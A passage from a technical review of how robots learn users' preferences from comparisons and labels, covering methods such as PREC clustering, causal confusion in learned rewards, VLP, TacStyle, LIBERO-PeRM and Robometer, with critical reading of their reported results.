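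where the weights add up to 1. Each training episode used new random weights, and the policy received them as an input. After training, adapting the robot to a user means finding five numbers. Unlike the axes in Torne and colleagues' freeform method, each objective has a formula that the researchers wrote.

Hwang and colleagues tried three ways of finding the weights. A user could steer the robot through one example, compare trajectories, or write an instruction for ChatGPT to translate into weights. In a group comparison, the user chose between two small groups of trajectories. All the trajectories in a group came from the same weights, which makes it easier to see what each group represents.

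People provided the examples and comparisons for five written scenarios, such as finding an object at midnight without waking a child. The researchers then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the weights matched those that experts had chosen, with 1 meaning the same proportions. Other participants saw two trajectories, one made for the given scenario and one for a different scenario, and said which suited the given scenario better.

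| What the user gave | Similarity to experts' weights | Right trajectory chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 ordinary comparisons | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 500 ordinary comparisons | 0.90 | – |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| One written instruction | 0.61 | 60.0% |

The similarity figures overstate how well the system matched users' preferences. Several of the paper's sample answers give one objective a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. A program that ignored the user and weighted all five objectives equally would score 0.71 against such a target. By that standard, one example or one instruction did no better than ignoring the user. The results from human choices are more favourable to the written instruction, but 60% is only ten percentage points above guessing.

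Group comparisons don't reduce the amount of video to watch, since 25 comparisons between groups of two involve 100 trajectories, as many as 50 ordinary comparisons. But they appear to make the same viewing more informative. People chose the right trajectory 65% of the time with group comparisons, compared with 55% with ordinary ones.

Changing the weights also changed how often the robot succeeded. It found the object in 68% of test episodes when exploring the house had four times the weight of each other objective, but in only 50% when safety had that weight. Hwang and colleagues don't include success among the objectives because they treat it as something every user expects. A user who asks for caution might therefore get a robot that fails more often, without being told.

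The fixed list of objectives is a bigger limitation. None of the five measures noise, so a request for quiet becomes a high weight on safety. The simulator scores safety from the number of unreachable places near the robot. Hwang and colleagues also assume that people's wishes stay constant and combine as a weighted sum, which can't represent somebody who wants speed up to a point and no collisions whatever the benefit. They leave to future work wishes that change or don't combine as a sum.

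### A few groups with shared preferences

Kim and colleagues' method, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), is a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each person. It sorts users into a small number of groups and gives each group its own reward model and policy. Unlike the clustering in Crowd-PrefRL, it doesn't require all users to label the same trajectories.

It works as follows:

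1. **Train an encoder without labels.** The program pools every user's trajectories and trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. To do this, the network has to learn a useful summary of how the robot moves. The program then freezes it, so careless labels can't distort the summary.
2. **Add a small reward model for each group.** Each one reads the frozen summary and scores every moment. A segment's score is the average over its moments, and the sigmoid of that score is the probability that a member of the group would call the segment good.
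3. **Assign users to groups.** For each user, the program multiplies together the probabilities that each group's model gives to that user's labels. The user joins the group with the highest result, adjusted for the assumed size of each group.
4. **Update the reward models with a leak.** Each model trains on its own members' labels at full weight and on everyone else's at a weight of 0.05.
5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4.** Kim and colleagues do this eight times.
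6. **Train one policy per group.** Each group's reward model scores the same stored trajectories, and a policy trains on the result.

Step 3 can work with few labels because choosing between a few existing models takes much less information than fitting a new one. Suppose one group's model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a user's labels, and another group's model assigns 60%. After ten labels, the evidence favours the first group by (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1.

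The leak in step 4 matters most for small groups. With 30 users who each give 50 labels, a group of two has 100 labels of its own. The other 1,400 labels, at a weight of 0.05, count as 70 more, which makes the model less likely to overfit two people's mistakes. A group of six has 300 labels and gets the equivalent of only 60 more from other users, so its own members have far more influence. But the leak also pulls the smallest groups, which are the ones a minority is most likely to be in, furthest towards everybody else's preferences.

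Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the two steps never worsens their overall measure of fit, as long as the assumed group sizes stay fixed. The proof doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best grouping.

#### Finding the groups

Kim and colleagues first tested whether PREC groups similar users together. Thirty simulated users each gave 50 good-or-bad labels in four simulated locomotion tasks. The researchers scored the grouping with the silhouette score, which compares each user's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means users are typically closer to another group than to their own.

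| Number of groups | PREC | Best rival | Separate model per user, then grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues gave the best rival the features behind the users' preferences, an advantage PREC did not have. PREC's lead is negligible with two groups and large with five. The lead also varies by task. With five groups, PREC scored 0.65 to the rival's 0.27 for a four-legged robot, but 0.37 to 0.25 for a two-legged walker.

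#### Serving the users

A second test measured how well the policies served users, who gave 50 labels each in two of the tasks and 100 in the other two. In some runs the labels were clean, and in others errors altered 16% or 28% of them. Kim and colleagues then scored each user's policy by that user's own preferences and summarised the 30 results in three ways:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average over all users.
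- Egalitarian welfare is the average over the worst-off 30%, here nine people.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean, the 30th root of all the users' results multiplied together. It falls sharply if anyone's result is close to zero.

Kim and colleagues report that when labels were clean, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures in every task. The other methods included a pooled model, a separate model for each user, and versions of the user-code method. This result largely held when labels were altered, although in the caption to their results they describe PREC more cautiously as near-best in most cases.

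Kim and colleagues did not test the user-code method under ideal conditions. They adapted it from comparisons to good-or-bad labels, simplified its encoder, and trained it on 30 users, whereas Poddar and colleagues had thousands of labelled sets. The result shows that user codes perform poorly when data is scarce, which is fair evidence about small projects but little evidence about large ones.

PREC also serves some users poorly. Averaged over two, three and five groups, the worst-off users scored 0.57 out of 1 for the running robot but only 0.17 for the four-legged one. Together, the encoder and the leak raised the worst-off users' score from 0.19 to 0.48 for the two-legged walker, but only from 0.56 to 0.57 for the running robot. For the four-legged robot without either component, the same comparison gives a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary average of 0.413. One of these figures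 must be wrong, because a geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary average.

#### How far simulated users resemble real ones

The evidence for PREC depends on how Kim and colleagues built the users. Each user scores a segment on three features, which for the hopping robot and the walker are saving energy, staying upright and moving with a regular gait. A user is defined only by three weights that add up to 1, and rates a segment as good if its weighted score is above 0.5.

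Real users would be harder to sort into groups. They may care about more than three things, and different users may care about different things. They also set different standards, whereas every simulated user has the same pass mark of 0.5. A strict person and a lenient person with the same priorities would give quite different good-or-bad labels, and PREC might put them in different groups. Asking users for comparisons instead of labels would avoid this problem. Some of the simulated populations in the grouping test had two or three clear clusters built in, but nobody knows whether preferences about home robots form clusters.

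Kim and colleagues argue for PREC mainly as a way to align devices such as exoskeletons, but they test it on simulated robots that hop, walk and run. They leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

### When a separate model for each user wins

Groups help when labels are scarce, but that advantage shrinks as each user gives more. A rough model shows why. Let n be the number of labels per user and m the number of users in a group. The error from having too few labels falls as labels increase, but a group model has a second error that doesn't, because its members aren't identical:

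error of a separate model ≈ c / n  
error of a group model ≈ c / (m × n) + d

The separate model is better once n exceeds (c/d) × (1 − 1/m). Here c depends on how noisy the labels and how complicated the preferences are, and d is the average squared distance between a user's preferences and the group's.

Suppose c is 100, d is 0.5 and each group has six people. With 50 labels per user, the separate model's error is 2 and the group model's is about 0.83. With 500 labels per user, the errors are 0.2 and about 0.53. The two errors are equal at about 167 labels per user. If preferences within each group were half as spread out, d would fall to 0.125 and the crossing point would rise to about 667. Noisier labels also raise the crossing point.

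Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of labels for the hopping robot. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better overall than separate models. With 500, separate models had the highest average and the highest Nash welfare. Five hundred is ten times the number of labels per task for each user in the worked budget, although a good-or-bad label on a short clip is much quicker to give than a comparison of two whole attempts.

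With few labels, the pooled model was the best or nearly the best for the worst-off users, but its score for them dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of conflicting labels. A pooled model may at first learn only what nearly everyone wants, such as staying upright, and start to favour the larger groups once it has enough data to distinguish finer preferences. A team could therefore conclude from a small pilot that a pooled model treats minorities well, then find that it serves them worse when trained on the full dataset.

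### Choosing between the average, the worst-off and the majority

No algorithm can decide whose benefit should count most when the robot can't please everyone. The choice comes up whenever several people share a robot, or when a company can afford only a few policies. Add a medium speed to the tea example, which brings the 60 most of the benefit and the 40 only a slight loss:

| Motion | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average |
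|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | −5 | −1.4 |
| Medium | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote picks fast, the highest average picks medium, and the rule that puts the worst-off user first picks slow. Voting doesn't require measuring how strongly people feel. Averaging accounts for strong feelings, but it lets small gains to many people outweigh a serious loss to a few. The last rule protects people who might be hurt or frightened, but it lets one very cautious person slow the robot down for everyone.

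Averaging also requires everyone's preferences to be on a common scale. Kim and colleagues had one because they wrote the users' preferences themselves, as numbers from 0 to 1. Comparisons from real users don't provide one. Nash welfare avoids part of this problem, since doubling one person's scale doesn't change which option has the highest geometric mean. But it needs a meaningful zero for each person and can't handle the negative numbers in the tea example. A study with real people would have to ask how much each difference matters to them, and users who know how the robot will use their answers have a reason to exaggerate.

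Some limits shouldn't depend on users' preferences. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised system could adapt to a user with harmful aims, and suggest letting its designers list what it mustn't personalise. For a home robot, that list might include how hard it may push against a person.

The number of groups is a similar choice. Kim and colleagues leave it to the company that deploys the robot, which has to validate every policy and so has a reason to keep the number low. But the number also determines how small a minority can be and still get its own policy. PREC chooses the groups that best explain all the labels together, so if there are too few groups, it may put three people with unusual needs among 100 users in a group with people unlike them.

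Before deciding how many groups to divide users into, a company could publish the worst-off users' results for several options and ask users or their representatives how much difference is acceptable. With as few as five policies, new users could also watch a short video of each and pick their own group.

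## Whether learned preferences carry over to new tasks

Letting each user label only ten of the 100 tasks in the worked budget saves a lot of time, but it works only if something the robot learns from those ten also holds for the other 90. Christiano et al., Yuan et al., and Torne et al. all tested their policies on the tasks they had collected labels for, so their results provide little evidence about whether learned preferences carry over to new tasks.

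### Five kinds of transfer

Suppose a robot has learned from comparisons to close a cupboard door gently. At least five things could then change, and the robot would need to have learned something different for the preference to carry over in each case.

| What is new | Example | What the robot needs to have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The same cupboard, seen from the other side of the kitchen | To recognise the door and the moment of contact wherever they appear |
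| Object | A heavy oven door | How the same push affects doors of different weight and stiffness |
| Task | Placing a glass on a table | A meaning of "gently" that isn't tied to doors |
| Robot | An arm with different joints | To judge what happens to the door, not how particular joints move |
| User | Somebody who is sensitive to noise | How people differ in what they call gentle, and how to find out what this person wants |

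Poddar and colleagues' user codes are one way to handle a new user on tasks the model already knows, but a new task raises a different problem. In a gentle attempt with either the door or the glass, two surfaces meet slowly and with little force. A reward model that had learned this from doors could also score attempts with the glass.

But the arm probably moved slowly throughout the gentle door attempts. A reward model that had learned to favour slow arms would match the door labels just as well. It would also give a high score to a robot that carries the glass slowly and then drops it from 3 centimetres, even though the glass hits the table at nearly 0.8 metres per second.

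Even if a reward model scores attempts at a new task correctly, the policy may still be unable to perform the task. For example, the reward model might correctly identify the gentlest placement of a glass while the policy breaks every glass it lifts. The policy might also place glasses reliably but not gently, even when asked to be gentle.

### When the reward model learns the wrong feature

Favouring slow arms is an example of causal confusion, or reliance on a spurious feature. The coloured cubes caused the same problem in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen even when a reward model has a great many labels and very high test accuracy.

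Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce trajectories of varying quality. A program, rather than people, then labelled pairs of trajectories using each task's known reward. Each reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons and received all the information it needed to work out the true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

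| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the worse policies. Under the learned reward for the feeding task, the policy trained on that reward averaged 277 points, and the policy trained on the true reward averaged 124. Policy training had therefore worked as intended, and the problem was in the learned reward.

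Most of the feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model should have learned to favour a short distance between spoon and mouth, but it often learned a signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. The invented numbers below illustrate why the labels didn't correct this.

| Position of the spoon | Score for a short distance | Score for a low signed difference |
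|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm behind the mouth | −15 | +15 |

The two rules give identical scores to any trajectory that stays in front of the face, so no number of held-out comparisons between such trajectories can distinguish them. During policy training, the robot then reaches the region where the rules differ and tries to move the spoon behind the person's head.

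In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun quickly, partly because the inputs included irrelevant information such as joint angles and joint speeds. The policy improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, and it did worse the more of them remained. Irrelevant detail is harder to remove from camera images, which always contain some.

Some of Tien and colleagues' reward models reached over 99% test accuracy but still produced poor policies. Developers therefore can't use accuracy on held-out comparisons from familiar tasks as evidence that preferences will transfer. They have to train a policy on the reward model's scores and watch what the robot does, or test the reward model on trajectories from a different source.

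Even when the reward is correct, a policy can learn the wrong feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

Tien and colleagues recommend covering a wider range of situations and asking for more labels as the policy learns. In the feeding task, comparisons that included a spoon behind the head would have distinguished the two rules. Similarly, a dataset meant to teach "gently" across tasks needs some attempts where a slow arm hits hard at the end and others where a fast arm slows just before contact.

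### Adapting to a new task with a few labels

One approach still collects labels for every new task, but fewer of them. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) pretrains a reward model on earlier tasks and then adapts it to the new one using people's comparisons. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another. The data from earlier tasks can take any form, as long as it contains enough information to estimate each task's reward. Hejna and Sadigh describe this approach as a significant departure from previous work, which had learned each new task in isolation.

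*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the policy to a new task. Its method, ANOLE, actively selects queries to identify the task and allows for wrong answers.

Earlier tasks can save many labels by narrowing down the possible goals of a new task. Suppose 1,000 equally likely goals remain. If every answer were right and ruled out half of the remaining goals, ten answers would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If 10% of answers were wrong, each would provide at most about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and the robot would need about 19 answers. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models without earlier tasks and used 700 comparisons for each robot task.

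The reduction in comparisons from pretraining depends on the new goal being one of the 1,000 goals. If a robot has only moved rigid objects, its earlier tasks may help little with folding a shirt. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model could still learn from comparisons of shirt folding, but it might need nearly as many as a model with no pretraining.

### Labels that follow from the instruction

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the need for any new labels. It trains a model to score how well a video fits a written instruction. To label a pair of videos from a new task, the program scores both against the new instruction and picks the one with the higher score.

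The training labels follow from how Liu and colleagues made the videos. A script for each task produced expert attempts, attempts that stopped halfway through the task's stages, and random movements. The program could then label three kinds of pair:

| Videos | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts to open a drawer | "Open the drawer" | The expert attempt beats the half-finished one, which beats random movement |
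| Two attempts to open a drawer | "Press the button" | A tie |
| One attempt to open a drawer and one to press a button | "Open the drawer" | The drawer attempt wins, even if it is random movement |

The instruction matters in all three, so the model can't just learn that smooth or purposeful movement is good. Most of the network is a transformer that combines video and text features from CLIP, a model that other researchers had already trained on a very large number of captioned images. A Bradley-Terry loss compares the two videos' scores. Ties count for a tenth as much as ordinary comparisons within a task, and comparisons across tasks count for half as much.

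Liu and colleagues trained the model on 45 of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested it on the other five. With 100 comparisons per test task, its labels matched those from the simulator's reward 97.4% of the time. On a second set of simulated tasks, with eight for training and three for testing, they matched 97.9% of the time.

They then used both kinds of labels to train policies on the five test tasks. P-IQL fits a reward model first, while IPL and CPL learn a policy directly from the comparisons.

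| Training method | Average success with labels from the simulator's reward | Average success with VLP's labels |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| IPL | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| CPL | 78.0% | 83.8% |

VLP's labels led to better policies than the simulator-reward labels used to check them. On the button-pressing task, where the two sets of labels agreed least (93%), P-IQL's success rate rose from 72.6% with the simulator's labels to 90.1% with VLP's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward doesn't represent the goal accurately in some tasks. If so, the 97.4% agreement partly measures how closely VLP's labels match a flawed reward.

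The test tasks are also similar to the training tasks. For example, the model was trained on opening a drawer and tested on closing one. This is still transfer to a new task, but a team shouldn't expect the same accuracy on less similar tasks, such as moving from drawers to laundry.

Liu and colleagues also changed the wording of the instructions. Accuracy was 97.0% whether the instruction gave the object's correct colour or the wrong one. They count this as strong generalisation, but it may also mean that colour words hardly affect the scores, which would be a problem for a user who asks for the red mug rather than the blue one.

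Liu and colleagues state in an earlier version of the paper that the training data involved no human annotations. The labels record only how much of the task the robot completed. They don't distinguish a gentle success from a rough one, so VLP can help a robot learn what to do on a new task but not how a particular user wants it done.

### Labelling only the two extremes of a style

Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, start from differences in how a robot does the same task, and attach words to them afterwards. The method has four parts:

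1. An encoder reads a whole demonstration and reduces it to a single number, z, which represents its style.
2. The policy receives z along with the robot's sensor readings, and learns to reproduce the demonstration's actions. Firm and gentle wipes involve different actions in the same situation, so the policy needs z to tell them apart.
3. An extra term in the loss makes differences in z proportional to differences in movement.
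4. When the robot runs, a language model reads the user's request and chooses z. It knows the current value and has a written label for each end of the range, such as "gentle" and "firm".

The loss is

loss = imitation loss + λ × average over pairs of (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β × dᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the average distance between the robot's states at matching moments of demonstrations i and j, β is a scaling factor, and λ controls how strictly the proportions must hold. If the gentlest wipe has a z of 0 and the firmest a z of 1, a wipe halfway between them should be close to 0.5. The language model's instructions tell it to move z by 10% to 20% of the range for a request such as "slightly firmer", which would take it from 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.7.

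Robledo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm wiping a table, with 30 demonstrations at five heights (a lower arm presses harder), and on a real arm helping a person fold a T-shirt, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. Some requests were for in-between styles missing from the demonstrations. TacStyle came closest to the requested style in both tasks. A policy that took the written request directly as input did about as well when every training style had labels, but worst when only the two extremes had them.

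TacStyle also handled relative requests better. When repeatedly asked to fold "a bit more loosely than before", it loosened the fold a little each time. The policies that took written requests directly soon settled on a similar tightness whether they were asked for looser or tighter folds.

Each task has its own policy, so the experiments show transfer to new styles within a task, not to new tasks. Adding a task would require new demonstrations that cover the whole range from gentle to firm, plus labels for the two ends. The experiments also involved no user's preferences. A language model wrote the labels and the requests, and the researchers measured error as distance from a target position.

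Two of those labels for each of five qualities on 100 tasks would come to 1,000 labels, or about 11 hours' work at 40 seconds each. The demonstrations would take far more work, and they would need to differ in little except style. If the firm wipes also started further to the left, z would reflect both differences. Robledo and colleagues have so far tried only one quality at a time, and say that combined requests such as "wipe firmly but slowly" need further work.

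### Carrying named styles to a new task

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) transfers style labels from one task to another. The labels, such as "grasp low" and "grasp high", describe a demonstration without ranking it, and either style is right when the user asks for it. The method assumes that the new task's demonstrations include both styles but are not labeled by style.

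Training has three steps:

1. On tasks with style labels, one VLM learns to do two things. It produces actions in response to an instruction that ends with, say, "Preference: grasp low", and it answers questions such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" about a short clip.
2. The program freezes a copy of the model and uses it to answer the same question about every demonstration of the new task.
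3. The policy trains on those demonstrations, with the answers added to the instructions.

Hong and colleagues tested five choices in simulation: a low or high grasp, a low or high release, a narrow or wide path around an obstacle, a grasp from the side or the top, and placing an object in the centre or corner. Each choice had eight labelled tasks, with 100 demonstrations per style, and one new task with 100 unlabelled demonstrations. Scripts produced the demonstrations, so the labels came from a rule. All the tasks involved picking up one object and placing it on another, so the new tasks were new combinations of objects. This is an easier test than transferring a preference from doors to glasses.

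The table shows two of the five choices. "Follows request" is the percentage of rollouts in the requested style.

| Training on the new task | Placement: follows request | Placement: success | Grasp height: follows request | Grasp height: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 67 | 88 | 85 |
| 100 demonstrations, no labels | 52 | 69 | 50 | 95 |
| 100 demonstrations, shuffled labels | 50 | 66 | 55 | 92 |
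| 100 demonstrations, model's own labels | 83 | 86 | 90 | 95 |
| 10 demonstrations, correct labels | 75 | 81 | 86 | 91 |
| 100 demonstrations, correct labels | 98 | 84 | 96 | 98 |

Before any training on the new task, the policy mostly followed requests but often failed the task. After training on unlabelled demonstrations, it no longer responded to requests and matched the requested style 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance with two styles. The same instruction had appeared with both styles, so the training data no longer connected the words to the movements. Adding the model's own labels restored the connection.

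Across all five choices, those labels were 96.4% accurate. The resulting policies followed requests 83.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for ordinary training without labels on the new task. The paper's abstract gives 84.8%, but its five results average 83.8%. Success rates were about the same (89.2% and 88.0%). In a separate test with two requests at once, such as a low release in the corner, the policy followed both in 93.8% of rollouts, compared with 42.5% without labels. The training data included every combination, so this doesn't test new ones.

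Hong and colleagues' experiments with a real arm are a stronger test because the tasks changed. In one experiment, the arm learned near and far paths for carrying an object around an obstacle, then had to push a bowl around an obstacle. In the other, it learned direct and rebound shots in air hockey, then had to play billiards. Across 40 trials, it followed the requested style in 37 and completed the task in 38, compared with 21 and 36 after ordinary training. The labels recorded the style of each demonstration rather than anyone's preference.

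Labelling by hand still gives better results. At the worked budget's rates, labelling 100 demonstrations for one choice would take about 67 minutes and cost $17, which seems worth paying to raise the placement score from 83 to 98. Labelling five choices on each of 100 tasks would cost about $8,300, which makes automatic labels more attractive. A project that uses them could have people label a small sample from each new task to check the model's accuracy, because a confident wrong label would teach the policy to do the opposite of what the user asked.

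The method works only with the styles in its list. If no demonstration of the new task shows a wide path, the labels can't supply one.

### A benchmark with 37 preferences

Hong and colleagues' tests cover a handful of binary choices. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, test 37 preferences, using an existing set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO. The preferences fall into three types:

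- Eight concern motion, such as "speed up" or "keep away from the stove".
- Fourteen concern a skill, such as "pick by the handle" or "push instead of picking up".
- Fifteen concern a user's profile, such as "prefer red objects" or "upper drawer for food and drink".

A LIBERO-PeRM task combines an instruction, a layout, a goal and one preference condition, which can be "no preference". LIBERO-PeRM has 312 tasks and about 40,800 trajectories, an average of more than 100 per task.

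| Part of the benchmark | Tasks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SinglePref | 100 | Following one preference |
| PrefScale | 100 | The effect of more data, and transfer to new layouts and tasks |
| PrefConflict | 48 | Requests that contradict each other or the task |
| PrefCompose | 64 | Two preferences at once |
| ComprePref | Reuses the others | Preferences implied by context, such as "Guests will use them immediately" for "speed up" |

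Li and colleagues chose the preferences, and a program checks whether the robot has satisfied them. It measures distance for "keep away from the stove", and a VLM inspects images for some skills. Fifteen people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility, but nobody compared trajectories to say which they preferred. The policies learn from demonstrations that satisfy a written preference, without a reward model. The results therefore show whether a policy can carry out a known preference in a new situation, not whether it can discover one.

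The benchmark reports two measures. Success is the share of attempts that complete the task. Satisfaction is

satisfaction = average over attempts of (success × mark)

where success is 1 or 0 and the mark for following the preference is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. An attempt that follows the preference but fails the task scores nothing.

#### Familiar and new layouts

Li and colleagues first tested six existing VLAs without training them on preferences. The best, π₀.₅, completed 97.6% of tasks with no preference to follow. With motion preferences it still succeeded 97.5% of the time, but its satisfaction score was only 24.4%. With skill preferences, success was 100% and satisfaction was 25%. In both cases, the average successful attempt earned a satisfaction mark of ¼. With user profiles, which can change the object the robot should pick up, success and satisfaction both fell to 19.1%.

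They then trained π₀.₅ on the preference demonstrations and tested it on the same tasks and preferences, both in familiar layouts with small changes in the objects' positions and in new layouts.

| Preferences | Familiar: success | Familiar: satisfaction | New layout: success | New layout: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 28.4% |
| Skill | 78.9% | 76.7% | 28.6% | 26.9% |
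| User profile | 86.7% | 85.2% | 34.0% | 20.6% |

Success fell by more than half even though only the layout was new. The average mark for a successful attempt, which is satisfaction divided by success, was 0.97 over all preferences in familiar layouts and 0.76 in new ones. If it had stayed at 0.97, satisfaction in new layouts would have been about 36% instead of 28%. Satisfaction fell from 82.5% mostly because the robot failed the task more often, and to a smaller extent because it ignored the preference.

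The two types in the table, skill preferences and user profiles, failed differently. When the robot succeeded in a new layout, its average mark was still 0.94 for skill preferences but 0.61 for user profiles. The lower mark suggests that the robot often moved the wrong object or used the wrong place. More grasping practice might help with skill preferences but probably wouldn't correct those choices.

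#### More layouts or more demonstrations

Li and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping its size at about 2,250 demonstrations. Spreading the demonstrations over five layouts gave better results in familiar layouts than using only two. With three layouts, adding demonstrations of the same tasks that showed no preference also helped. Li and colleagues suggest that these extra demonstrations help the policy separate the preference from the task and the scene, much as examples of arms that move fast but touch softly would help a reward model separate speed from gentleness.

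In new layouts, success rose as the dataset grew. But the larger datasets also had more layouts, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of extra demonstrations. When both the layout and the task were new, success and satisfaction stayed far below their levels in familiar layouts and tasks. The robot usually satisfied the preference if it finished the task, but it had difficulty doing both in a new combination of layout and task.

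For the worked budget, this is a reason to split each task's 200 rollouts across five layouts, with 40 in each, instead of two layouts with 100 in each. Rearranging the scene more often would add some time. The evidence comes from one policy in simulation, so a team could test the finding on a few tasks first.

#### Combining preferences

New combinations of preferences were also difficult. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied both together in 25.0% of attempts. Li and colleagues also trained it on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then tested it on the second alone. It completed the task 37.5% of the time but never satisfied the second preference. Torne and colleagues' policy combined "fast" with "right peg", but this was one pair of qualities in one simple task.

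When Li and colleagues asked for contradictory preferences, the preference satisfaction rate fell to 47.8%, even though satisfying either one counted. When a preference contradicted the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, the preference in 29.2% and neither in 37.5%. A home robot would do better to ask the user what they meant, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Learning preferences can also damage a robot's existing skills. When Li and colleagues trained the model on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, its success rate was 52.3% when no preference was given. Training on both together raised this to 91.0%. Compared with training on preferences alone, it also raised satisfaction from 42.6% to 70.1% when context implied the preference. However, success with motion preferences fell from 90.0% to 66.9%, so mixing the data isn't a complete solution.

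### Human scores for peeling fruit and vegetables

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes using 50 to 200 demonstrations, then used one human expert's labels to improve the quality of the peeling.

The expert assigned the thickness of the peel to one of six categories for every half-second of the recording, and also gave the whole trajectory a single score covering qualities such as continuity, smoothness and defects. The reward at each moment was a weighted sum of these two labels, and a reward model learned to predict it.

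Lin and colleagues then froze the original policy and trained a small network to correct its actions. They trained the network on the demonstrations, weighting each moment in proportion to exp(β × reward). If β were 2, for example, a moment with a reward of 1 would count about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. This fine-tuning improved performance by up to 40%, but each comparison used only five trials.

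The robot succeeded in all its tests on the foods it had trained on. Lin and colleagues also gave it foods it had never peeled, with ten trials per food. A peel counted as a success if its overall quality score was above 3.

| Trained on | Tested on | Success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Pear | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Potato | Daikon radish | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Cucumber | Zucchini | 50% | 24% to 76% |

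This is transfer to a new object, with the same knife, arm and task. Lin and colleagues credit it to the combination of vision, position and force sensing, and the figures don't show how much the expert's labels contributed. The expert also applied one fixed set of criteria to every food. Someone who cares more about saving flesh than about a smooth peel might score the same attempts differently, and the study doesn't try to learn such differences.

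The zucchini result was the weakest, even though a zucchini looks much like a cucumber. Lin and colleagues suggest that its firmer skin and softer flesh change the forces on the knife more than the other two substitutions. With ten trials per food, the difference could also be due to chance. If their explanation is right, a dataset for tasks like this needs objects that respond differently to force, and visual variety alone won't ensure that.

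## Comparisons made without human annotators

A dataset varied enough for preferences to carry over to new tasks would be expensive to label by hand. At the rates in the worked budget, a million labels would take about 11,000 hours and cost about $167,000. Many of those labels would also be obvious. If a project has recorded that one attempt plated the toast and another left it in the tray, a program can label the pair without anyone watching the attempts.

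This is why the largest datasets for training robot reward models contain few human preference labels. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) write that they would ideally have used a large set of robot trajectories with preference labels, but that "preference annotations over robot trajectories are limited". They instead generated comparisons from over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, and trained Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, on these comparisons.

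### Three ways to make a pair

The program makes pairs from recorded outcomes, from instructions and from reversed video.

| Source of the pair | Preferred video | Other video |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | An expert opening a drawer | A failed attempt to open the drawer |
| Instructions | A robot opening a drawer, when the instruction is "open the drawer" | A robot doing a different task |
| Reversed video | An expert opening a drawer | The same video with some or all of it played backwards, so that the drawer closes again |

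In datasets that record partial progress instead of success or failure, the attempt with more progress counts as the better one. VLP used similar pairs of instructions. The reversed videos look like a robot undoing its own work, which often happens when a policy learns by trial and error.

Robometer starts from a pretrained VLM with about four billion parameters. It reads the instruction and eight frames from each video, so the length of a video can't give away the answer. It then predicts three things: which video makes more progress, how much of the task is complete at each frame of the first video, and whether the task is finished at each of those frames. Training minimises

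loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The preference loss is the usual log loss on the network's choice between the two videos. The progress loss compares the network's progress estimate with a label. The label for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so the second of eight frames is labeled 0.25. The success loss likewise compares the network's success estimate with a yes-or-no label for each frame.

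Most failed attempts have no progress labels. If a robot lifts a piece of toast, drops it and picks it up again, it is hard to say what percentage of the task is complete at each moment. Reward models that learn only from progress labels can't make much use of failures, but Robometer can still learn that a failed attempt was worse than a successful one.

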